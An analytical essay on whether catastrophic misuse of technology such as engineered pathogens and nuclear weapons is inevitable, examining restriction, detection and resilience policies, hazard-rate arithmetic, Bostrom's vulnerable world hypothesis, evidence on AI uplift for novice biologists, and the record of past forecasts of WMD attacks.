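# Belief in Inevitable Misuse and the Design of Catastrophic-Risk Policy

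## What does it mean to treat misuse as certain?

Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm, as opposed to an accident. Since the first nuclear weapons, governments have planned for the possibility that someone will use a powerful technology to kill people on a very large scale. Their concerns now include engineered pathogens, attacks on computer networks, and AI systems that could help with either. Some of the people who advise on these plans believe that catastrophic misuse will happen eventually. Many who hold this inevitability belief conclude that society should focus on surviving attacks, since it cannot stop them all. Others with the same belief argue for the strictest controls they can get.

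The disagreement is fundamentally about how to allocate money and political effort. Suppose that a government has a fixed budget and that a new laboratory technique would let a small team build a dangerous virus. The government could pay inspectors to license every laboratory that uses the technique, fund a network of clinics that test patients' samples to detect unusual infections early, or stockpile vaccines. Money spent on inspectors can't be spent on vaccines, so an official who is sure that the virus will come has reason to prefer the vaccines.

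The licence is an example of restriction, which keeps a dangerous capability from those who would misuse it. Export controls, secrecy and limits on release are other examples. The network of clinics is a form of detection. It reveals an attack under way, while other detection measures reveal preparations for one. The stored vaccines are a form of resilience, which reduces the harm an attack does. Some resilience comes from hardening targets beforehand, for instance by dividing a computer network into sections so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest. The rest is response capacity, which is used once an attack has begun and includes vaccine production, stockpiles and emergency teams.

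### A measure that fits every class

Real measures are harder to sort, and the standard example is the screening of DNA orders. Biologists buy synthetic DNA from firms that make it to match a sequence the customer sends. A firm that screens compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and declines to ship if it finds a problem. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces the path from firms' first voluntary screening to executive and legislative action in the United States, with parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

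On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy that carries penalties. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI.

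Refusing an order is therefore restriction, and reporting it to the FBI is detection. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, lists DNA synthesis screening as a way of building resilience. It divides resilience into four overlapping functions (resist, absorb, recover, adapt) and puts screening under "resist", which covers anything that reduces the likelihood or severity of a shock before it occurs. Early detection networks fall under "absorb" and stockpiles under "recover". This definition excludes very little. Even an export control on laboratory equipment would count, because it makes a shock less likely. The report's glossary defines resilience more narrowly, as the ability to absorb, adapt to and recover from shocks, and screening would seem not to qualify under that definition.

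Part of the confusion arises because people differ, often without saying so, on which technology they count as dangerous. To someone worried about AI models that can teach virology, screening DNA synthesis orders looks like resilience, because it leaves the models alone and strengthens the world around them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, includes screening rules among the defensive measures she would like in place of an indefinite effort to keep capable models out of circulation. To a biologist whose order the firm has just turned down, the same rule is a restriction on DNA synthesis. Definitions of "resilience" also differ. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use the word only for a society's capacity to adapt.

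Advocates of screening have described it in different terms to suit the occasion, none of them false. The White House's *Framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2024), which the new policy replaced, recommended it as a way to prevent misuse. Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI, calls the purchase of DNA a moment to "detect and prevent" harm, and wants screening to be one of several layers of defence. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, presents it as a way to gain time while defences catch up. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, praises screening as among the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures available.

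Whether a measure is labeled restriction or resilience matters when someone argues for or against a whole class. For example, if policymakers follow the advice "attacks are inevitable, so move the money from restriction to resilience", screening keeps its budget if it counts as resilience but faces cuts if it counts as restriction. Someone who counts screening as resilience can also credit resilience with every attack that a refused order prevented, and then cite that record in a case against restriction.

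The American policy has already raised a budget question of this kind. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the journal *Science*, relays Gigi Gronvall's view that screening is necessary but only one tool among many. Gronvall, of Johns Hopkins University, wants more resources for vaccine development and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or man-made. Under the broad definition, she is asking to move effort around within resilience, but it is clearer to say that she wants more response capacity alongside a restriction she accepts. Most of this confusion can be avoided by sorting measures according to whether they withhold a capability, reveal an attack or limit the damage, and allowing one measure to do two of these things. Screening then counts as both restriction and detection.

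### What exactly is supposed to be certain

"Misuse is inevitable" usually combines three claims: that the capability will spread until people with bad intentions can get it, that one of them will attack with it, and that the attack will be catastrophic. Each can be true without the next. A capability may spread widely without anyone choosing to kill with it, and an attacker may fail, or succeed on a scale that a city's hospitals can manage.

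Toner lays out a common argument about AI in numbered steps that keep these claims fairly distinct. AI is advancing in fields such as coding and scientific research. Sufficiently advanced systems could make massively harmful attacks much easier. There are enough hostile people in the world to assume that some will try. Society is not set up to stop them reliably, and even one attack could be catastrophic. The conclusion is that the only answer is to prevent widespread access to such models. Toner thinks the steps before the conclusion are basically right but the conclusion is probably wrong. The argument treats an attempt as certain, but a catastrophe only as something that "could" follow, so a reader who takes the catastrophe as certain too has added to the argument.

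The claims also bear on different measures. If spread is certain, restriction can at best delay it, though the delay may be very valuable. If attempts are certain, detection will have something to find. Certainty about catastrophe would undermine the case for every measure, including resilience, because a vaccine stockpile would be as useless as a licence if mass death were coming whatever anyone did. So anyone who infers from inevitable misuse that society should build up its resilience must believe that the attack is certain but the scale of the harm is not. Most people who make the inference probably do believe this, though the slogan doesn't make the distinction clear.

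"Inevitable" can also mean either certain whatever anyone does or certain only if nothing is done, and these meanings have nearly opposite implications for action. Matthew Rendall, a scholar of international relations at the University of Nottingham, uses the second meaning in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022). He argues that nuclear catastrophe is inevitable in the long run "if nothing is done", and compares it with an asteroid strike, which is sure to come one day unless somebody deflects the asteroid. He wants analysts and activists to stress this long-term inevitability because he hopes it will move governments to act. His proposals include research on stable peace and forms of deterrence that would make a nuclear winter less likely and less severe.

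Outside academic writing, people who call a disaster inevitable seldom say whether they mean it will happen whatever anyone does or only if nothing is done to prevent it. Rendall cites a 1999 Russian poll in which 28.7 per cent of respondents called a third world war inevitable. The figure doesn't show how many of them thought the war was unavoidable and how many thought their leaders were failing to avoid it. The second group has far more reason than the first to support a disarmament treaty.

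### Soon, and in the long run

The remaining source of confusion is time. Rendall's general principle is that any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is all but inevitable, given enough time. His example is a city with ten murders a year. Barring drastic change, we can be confident that somebody will be murdered there in the next decade, even though each murder is avoidable. The principle holds as long as the probability does not dwindle away, but "enough time" could mean ten years or ten thousand.

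The arithmetic is short. The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. If λ is constant, the chance of getting through a very short interval Δt without the event is about 1 − λΔt. Multiplying these chances together over a period T gives e^(−λT) as the chance that the event never happens in that period. The chance of at least one event by time T is therefore

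1 − e^(−λT).

| Hazard rate | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% a year | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% a year | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Over a thousand years, most people would call the event in either of the first two rows inevitable, or close to it. Over a century, which is longer than any government plans for, the first is more likely than not and the second has less than a one in five chance. Cutting the hazard rate from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent raises the average wait from 100 years to 500, though the event remains just as certain in the limit. A person who says "it will happen eventually, so prevention is pointless" is considering only the limit and ignoring the finite periods in which people live.

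Rendall's own estimate shows that long-run certainty is compatible with very different annual risks. As a ballpark figure, he thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. If "closer" means closer in orders of magnitude, this rules out only rates below about one in ten thousand, the bottom row of the table. The chance of a century without nuclear war is 99% at that rate and 37% at one in a hundred. Either rate, if it held indefinitely, would make nuclear war certain in the end, but a government would want to know which one it faced.

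The formula also shows that an attack can be nearly certain even when a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that terrorists attempt a biological attack once a year on average, and that each attempt independently has a one in a hundred chance of becoming a catastrophe. An attempt within ten years is then practically certain (99.995 per cent). The hazard rate for catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, so the chance of a catastrophe in that decade is about 10 per cent.

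If better vaccines reduced the share of attempts that become catastrophes to one in five hundred, the hazard rate would fall to 0.2 per cent. Restriction alone would have the same effect if it cut the number of attempts to one every five years. An attempt within the decade would then still be 86 per cent likely, and a commentator could reasonably say that an attack was coming, but the chance of catastrophe would have fallen by four fifths. The near-certainty of an attempt does not show which route is cheaper.

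A constant hazard rate is a simplification, and the long-run conclusion depends on it. The rate may rise as a technology gets cheaper, or fall as defences improve. If it falls fast enough, the event never becomes certain. For example, if the rate starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every 35 years, the chance that the event ever happens is about 40 per cent. Misuse is therefore "certain unless we act" only if the rate does not fall too fast. Rendall similarly grants that, if the risk is low enough, people may solve the problem before the war breaks out, but the record of the Cold War makes him doubt that they would have enough time.

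What people believe about the future can also change the hazard rate. A self-defeating forecast provokes action that prevents what it predicted, as when a warning about a plot leads police to the plotters. A self-fulfilling forecast helps cause what it predicted. For example, a government convinced that a weapon will spread regardless may stop guarding the materials, and the weapon then spreads. People who say that misuse is certain unless governments act hope their forecast will be self-defeating. Such a forecast is hard to check afterwards, because years without an attack could follow either a warning that worked or a false alarm.

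## Are the arguments that misuse is inevitable sound?

People who call misuse inevitable usually give one of four reasons: many people will be capable of it, some invention will make it too easy, a small yearly risk adds up, or one laboratory will release what another holds back. All four have some force, but each needs an extra assumption to show that misuse is certain.

### Enough capable people

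Suppose that N people are able to carry out an attack, and that each of them does so in a given year with probability p. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody attacks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one attack is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 1 in 100,000, the probability is about 1 per cent for 1,000 capable people, 10 per cent for 10,000 and 63 per cent for 100,000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), points out that such a probability approaches 1 as the number of actors grows. He finds it plausible that a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity.

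The argument depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose that p is zero in nine years out of ten, and 1 in 10,000 in the tenth, when some war or ideology stirs people up. The average is still 1 in 100,000, and 100,000 capable people still produce one attack a year on average. But the attacks now come in bursts of about ten, and the chance of an attack in a randomly chosen year is 10 per cent instead of 63. Imitation has a similar effect, since one spectacular attack may inspire others.

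The value of p also probably changes as N grows, because the people who gain a capability late may differ from those who had it first. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, quantifies this for one narrow threat, a lone individual or very small group that engineers a virus to start an epidemic. He estimates that about 89,000 people could do this today. He expects about 0.3 per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology to try in a given year, compared with 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 per million of everyone else. He thinks one attempt in five would start an epidemic.

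The result is a 0.15 per cent chance of such an epidemic each year. If that rate held for a century, the chance of at least one would be about 14 per cent. Righetti's 90 per cent range is wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent a year, which gives a chance of between 2 and 76 per cent over the century. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model, and their median estimate was slightly lower than his, at 0.1 per cent a year. Calling this kind of attack inevitable within a lifetime goes well beyond these estimates.

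Righetti also models a future in which AI systems coach people through the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, to about 1 per cent. The chance grows more slowly than the number of capable people because most of the newcomers come from groups he expects to try less often. He still doubles the rate of attempts in the two less-trained groups, assuming that easier methods would tempt more of them to try.

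Restriction reduces N, the number of capable people. In the first example, cutting N from 100,000 to 1,000 lowers the yearly chance of an attack from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, uses the many-actors argument in this way. Its author believes that large numbers of people would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, and so favours screening DNA orders, safeguards on AI models used in biology, and more spending on intelligence.

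Restriction does less to lower the chance of an attack once a capability is widespread. With a million capable people and the same p, an attack within the year is practically certain, and halving N lowers the chance only to 99.3 per cent. The expected number of attacks still falls from ten a year to five, which is a large gain if each attack does limited damage but a small one if a single attack would be ruinous.

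### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's main argument is about an invention that would make mass destruction easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do moderate harm or have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he credits to luck rather than wise policy, and he notes that people can't put a ball back.

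Bostrom's central example, "easy nukes", is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Secrecy would have failed, since physicists in other countries would have made the same discovery. Confiscation would have failed because the ingredients are everywhere. Deterrence would not have stopped what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Although one bomb would not end a civilisation, hundreds of people acting separately could each destroy a city.

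Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a general version of this story. It holds that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do today. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

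Bostrom's hypothesis is a claim about what is certain unless something changes. He regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His thought experiment about glass and batteries shows that a black ball is conceivable, but it can't establish that the urn contains one.

His other examples show how much the outcome depends on the size of the harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, he thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. People would make determined attempts in both cases, but only in the second would an attempt be likely to end civilisation.

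Bostrom sees limited promise in trying to change what people want. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, even to within several orders of magnitude. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so halving the number of attackers covers about a tenth of the range if the uncertainty spans three orders, and about a twentieth if it spans six.

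That leads him to policing and global governance. States would need to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, and a global authority would have to ensure that every state did so. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He also argues that waiting for a clear threat is risky, because such a system takes years to build and there might be only days of warning.

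Defenders of open societies can reply without rejecting the hypothesis. Whether an invention is a black ball depends on what else people have invented by the time it appears. Cheap, fast vaccines or better protective equipment might turn a civilisation-ending pathogen into a manageable one. If most dangerous inventions can be countered in this way, a society where many people are free to do research is more likely to find the defence in time, while broad controls may delay the defence along with the weapon.

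Bostrom accepts part of this. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, and agrees that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. But he worries that for some weapons, attack may keep its advantage over defense even at technological maturity. The crux of the dispute seems to me to be how often defenses exist, and neither side has much evidence on this beyond examples.

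Others fear that the safeguards would be more dangerous than the misuse they are meant to prevent. A government could use a surveillance system capable of stopping every plotter to suppress dissidents too, and a bad world government would have no rival to expose its failures. Bostrom concedes this, and adds that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Stronger domestic control might therefore make some catastrophes more likely. He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh the risks. If a Panopticon removed a 1 per cent yearly risk of devastation but created a 1 per cent yearly risk of permanent tyranny, it would be a bad trade for most people.

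Bostrom suggests starting with narrower steps, including background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and stricter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers. These are worth having even if a black ball is fairly unlikely, whereas requiring everyone to wear a surveillance camera is not.

### Waiting long enough

Rendall argues that nuclear war is inevitable in the long run if nothing is done. His argument does not depend on any new invention, because the weapons already exist. He says that deterrence could last forever only if every part of it always worked and planners foresaw every contingency. He compares this to flying. Passengers are mostly right to credit the pilot and engineers for a safe landing, but planes occasionally crash, and no airline can count on avoiding crashes indefinitely.

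The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom Rendall quotes, observed that over eight thousand years people may have concerns other than nuclear war, and will probably have colonies in space. Whether people have that long before a nuclear war depends on the yearly risk.

Scholars disagree about what the record shows about the risk of nuclear war. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war. He also cites Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the probability of one was very low throughout. The years since 1945 can't settle this. With a constant risk of 5 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be about 2 per cent, so a rate that high looks implausible. At 1 per cent a year the chance is 44 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent it is 99 per cent. The absence of nuclear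 war is therefore only about twice as likely at 0.01 per cent as at 1 per cent, and someone who started out believing in 1 per cent has little reason to give it up.

The argument is harder to apply to misuse by small groups. Rendall's long-run risk of nuclear war includes accidents, such as a war started by a false alarm, as well as misuse. Nuclear deterrence has also stayed roughly the same for decades, whereas the tools of biology and computing change within a few years. An estimate of today's rate of misuse for engineered pathogens is almost useless for predicting the rate in 2100, so extrapolating it over centuries isn't very informative.

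### If we don't, someone else will

Scientists and companies often defend a risky project by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Sometimes they are right that somebody else would. Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, but Bostrom, drawing on the historian David Holloway, writes that the Soviet effort would have succeeded without them within another year or two.

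Bostrom argues that timing can matter a lot even if every possible technology will eventually be developed, because the defence may arrive before or after the weapon. The risk added by publishing first is roughly the extra yearly risk multiplied by the number of years gained. Suppose that publishing a method adds 0.2 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe. If someone else would publish it in five years, publishing now adds about one percentage point. If someone else would publish it next month, publishing now adds less than 0.02 percentage points. The same reasoning can favour publication if it brings a vaccine forward by five years.

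Who would rediscover the information also matters. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* distinguishes between a few highly sophisticated adversaries and a large number of unsophisticated ones. Sharing an easily discovered fact widely helps well-meaning researchers and adds little risk from sophisticated adversaries, who probably know it already or will soon find it. But publicising even an easy discovery can be dangerous, because unsophisticated adversaries might never have found it. The argument that bad actors already know something therefore depends on which bad actors are meant.

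Another weakness of the argument that someone else will publish anyway is that every laboratory can make it. If 20 laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous method this year, the chance that at least one does is 88 per cent. If one laboratory resolves never to publish, the chance falls only to 86 per cent, so its director can fairly say that restraint achieves little. But a common rule that cut each laboratory's chance to 1 per cent would reduce the overall chance to 18 per cent. The argument is therefore reasonable about what one laboratory can achieve alone, but it is a bad argument against a rule for all of them. If enough directors believe it, they will help bring about the publication they predict.

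The premise that misuse is inevitable needs to be checked again as circumstances change. Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but they kept working after Germany was defeated.

### Skill that instructions do not convey

The main empirical objection is that N is much smaller than it looks. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), and Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), studied past biological weapons work, partly by interviewing scientists who took part in it. They argue that materials and written protocols are the easier part to obtain. A programme also needs tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice rather than from written instructions, and an organisation that lets specialists work together for years, which is difficult when secrecy keeps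 them apart.

Vogel's best-known case is the synthesis of poliovirus from mail-order DNA, which a team in New York State reported in 2002. Many commentators took it as proof that anyone could now make a virus. Vogel found that one stage of the work relied on a delicate preparation that even experienced laboratories struggled to get right.

People have long predicted that biology would become easy. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, which aims to challenge what it calls myths about the subject, quotes a 2008 article that imagined people of average intelligence creating novel organisms in their garages. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) reports that the two terrorist groups that made the most serious efforts to produce biological agents, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaida, both failed. But these are only two cases, and the need for tacit knowledge doesn't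 stop an attacker who already has it. Leitenberg treats the professionally prepared anthrax mailed in the United States in 2001 as a sign of what a skilled person could do.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) offers a simple model that helps show when skill outweighs numbers. It treats a biological attack as a chain of independent steps, all of which must succeed. It assumes that resources follow a power law, with very many weak actors and a handful of strong ones. The chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, which is close to zero for the weakest actors, then rises steeply with resources before levelling off. In an invented example, 100,000 weak actors each have a one in five chance at every step, ten strong actors each have a nine in ten chance, and everybody tries once.

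| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 800 | 7.3 |

*Who Should We Fear More* reports that when an attack requires a long chain of steps, the culprit behind any successful attack is almost certainly a strong actor, even though weak actors outnumber strong ones ten thousand to one. As the chain gets shorter, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits. The paper adds that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits what actors can do. If nine steps each have a 90% chance of success and the tenth has a 0.1% chance, making the nine easier steps certain to succeed raises the overall chance of success less than threefold, while making the hard step ten times as likely to succeed raises it tenfold.

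In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that the hardest step towards a global catastrophe is establishing how well an agent will spread. The agent would have to be both new and able to spread by itself, and nobody can calculate its spread from its design because most of that depends on the hosts and their surroundings. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 genetic letters, while the human genome has 2.9 billion. A developer would therefore have to test for spread at great expense, and Montague doubts that AI could remove the need, since what is missing is real-world data. He thinks only a well-funded and deliberately hostile programme could succeed, so he would put less effort into controlling widespread access and more into intelligence that detects large programmes.

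Montague rates this step as at least tens of thousands of times harder than the ones before it, but that is a judgement, not a measurement. His argument also does not rule out smaller attacks. He concedes that smallpox is an exception, which is already known to spread and which an attacker could plausibly obtain only by synthesising it. He expects existing vaccines and knowledge to make an outbreak containable, which may be true but depends on governments having enough response capacity when the outbreak begins.

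### Is the barrier falling?

A skill barrier can last for decades and then fall, so past failures are only a partial guide to future attempts. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that it is hard to identify the barriers to biological attacks and even harder to know whether AI is lowering them. AI systems have improved quickly on written biology tests, and Righetti quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. But written tests are a poor measure of hands-on skills.

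Laboratory trials provide more direct evidence. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either AI models or only the internet. The participants attempted tasks that together resembled building a virus from genetic material. The core sequence was completed by 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A combined estimate put the AI group's success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the internet group, with an uncertainty range from about 0.7 to 2.6.

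More than nine in ten novices failed even though they had a working laboratory and didn't need to hide from the police, which fits the tacit-knowledge objection well. The trial is much weaker evidence that AI makes no difference, because the range includes a more than doubled success rate. Later models may also do better than those tested, which date from mid-2025. Righetti's scenario of a sevenfold increase in risk assumes, among other things, a trial in which AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. The 2025 trial found nothing close to that, although its tasks only approximated the real work.

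Capability is only half of the formula. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it gives would-be attackers no special reason to choose biology. The paper describes robotics and automated laboratories as a more serious prospect, because they could reduce the competence an attacker needs. Trials that measure how well novices learn bench work would miss that change, since a machine would do the work.

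## How have past forecasts of certain attack turned out?

Many people have predicted a mass-casualty attack by a particular date, and most of those dates have passed. The record shows how much confidence such warnings have deserved and how often people misread them, but it can't establish whether an attack will come next year.

### Eight warnings

Some forecasters claimed certainty. The British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told an American scientific audience in December 1960 that nuclear bombs would go off within ten years unless governments agreed to restrict them. In 1961 John Wharton, writing in the *Saturday Review*, gave the United States until 1980. In 2005 Senator Bill Frist, who co-wrote the law that began large US spending on biodefence, called a bioterror attack inevitable. The wording of the last two forecasts comes from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg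 2009), a sceptical review of the subject.

Other forecasters gave odds, including Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004). Senator Richard Lugar collected probabilities from 85 experts for *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005). A commission set up by Congress to study weapons of mass destruction (WMD), led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, gave its own odds in *World at Risk* (2008).

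Sceptics like to quote failed warnings, so a list of famous forecasts contains too many of them. The table therefore includes two that came true. Stanley Baldwin, then a senior British minister, warned Parliament in 1932 about bombing from the air, and the US Commission on National Security/21st Century warned in 1999 of attacks on American soil. Eight entries chosen this way can't show what share of all such warnings come true.

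| Forecast | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin, 1932 | "The bomber will always get through" | None | Came true: air raids killed about 60,000 British civilians in the Second World War |
| Snow, 1960 | Without an arms agreement, "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off" | 1970 | No nuclear attack, but some partial agreements |
| Wharton, 1961 | "Barring a miracle", nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological warfare will devastate the United States | 1980 | Did not happen |
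| US Commission on National Security, 1999 | "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers" | 2025 | Came true on 11 September 2001, with about 3,000 deaths |
| Allison, 2004 | On the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America is "more likely than not" | 2014 | Did not happen |
| Frist, 2005 | "An inevitable bio-terror attack" | 2015 | No mass-casualty attack |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | 29.2% chance of a nuclear attack anywhere, 32.6% of a major biological terrorist attack (averages) | 2015 | Neither happened |
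| WMD Commission, 2008 | Unless the world acts decisively, terrorist use of a WMD somewhere is "more likely than not" | End of 2013 | Did not happen, on the usual definition of a WMD |

Several of these verdicts depend on definitions. Frist didn't say how large the attack would be. Mauroni (2014), in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, counts a few abortive attempts to use ricin, a plant toxin, among the events of the period, and a generous scorer could call one of those a bioterror attack. Mauroni also sets aside the FBI's definition of a WMD, which covers explosives. The commission was right under that definition, since American prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber of 2013 with using a WMD. The deadliest chemical attack of those years killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in August 2013, but it doesn't count as terrorism because Western governments blamed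 the Syrian army.

The two successful forecasts were fairly easy to get right. Baldwin set no date, and the 1999 commission allowed 25 years and didn't restrict its forecast of deaths to any type of weapon. Baldwin's case also shows that people can correctly expect an attack but badly misjudge its scale. British planners in the late 1930s expected bombing to kill about 600,000 people in the first two months, roughly ten times as many as it killed in Britain during the whole war.

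### What a miss is worth

A forecast that an attack is certain by 1980 is wrong if 1980 passes without one. Wharton's forecast was therefore wrong, unless a miracle prevented the attack. Snow's is harder to judge because it was conditional. Governments signed a partial test ban in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but the arms race he feared continued.

A miss is much weaker evidence against a forecast of "more likely than not" than against a forecast of near-certainty. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of an attack within five years, a sceptic gives 5 per cent, and no attack comes. The sceptic gave this outcome a 95 per cent chance and the other forecaster gave it 50 per cent, so it favours the sceptic by a factor of 1.9. Someone who had considered them equally likely to be right should now put the sceptic's chance of being right at 66 per cent. If the first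 forecaster had said 95 per cent, the same miss would raise the sceptic's chance of being right to 95 per cent.

Four misses in a row, each in a separate five-year period, would favour the sceptic by a factor of 13 over someone who kept saying 50 per cent. But the forecasts by Allison, Lugar's experts and the commission cover overlapping years between 2004 and 2015, so a single decade without an attack accounts for all three misses. Allison also answered Lugar's questionnaire and then sat on the WMD Commission, so treating the forecasts as three independent warnings, or three independent failures, partly counts his opinion three times.

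As with nuclear war, years without an attack are only weak evidence against a small risk. If the yearly chance of an attack had been constant at about 13 per cent since 2005, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in twenty-one years, so the lack of attacks is strong evidence only against yearly chances higher than that.

### The Lugar survey

Lugar, who then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent his questionnaire to 132 experts in late 2004 and early 2005. He asked for the probability of each of four kinds of attack somewhere in the world within five years and within ten. The nuclear question covered an attack by anyone, while the others covered only attacks by terrorists. A biological or chemical attack counted only if it caused numerous fatalities, and a radiological one (a "dirty bomb") only if it affected a major part of a city.

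| Attack | Five years: average (median) | Ten years: average (median) | Chance of no attack in ten years, if the average was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) | 71% |
| Biological | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) | 67% |
| Chemical | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) | 70% |
| Radiological | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) | 60% |

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that none of these attacks had happened since 2005. This is consistent with the average forecasts taken individually, because each put the chance of an attack below 50 per cent. A 16 per cent forecast can be valid even if no attack occurs, although a 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk joked that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid.

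Together the four averages look somewhat worse. If the four kinds of attack were independent, the chance of escaping all of them for ten years would be about 20 per cent. Lugar pointed out that they aren't independent and put the combined risk at up to 70 per cent over ten years, which leaves at least a 30 per cent chance of escape. Booker and colleagues could not work out how he got this figure. An outcome with a 20 or 30 per cent chance does not refute the forecasts.

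Booker and colleagues are harsher, calling the experts' predictive ability poor. One of their tests counts the experts who answered exactly zero, who made up between 1 and 5 per cent depending on the question. This is an odd standard, since giving a 5 per cent chance to something that doesn't happen isn't a mistake. A better test extends the five-year answers to four successive periods, up to 2025. If the risk was 15 per cent per period, the chance of no attack in all four was 52 per cent. If it was 55 per cent, the chance was only 4 per cent. Although this assumes that the risk stayed constant for twenty years, which nobody had asked the experts to say, it is strong evidence against the higher estimates.

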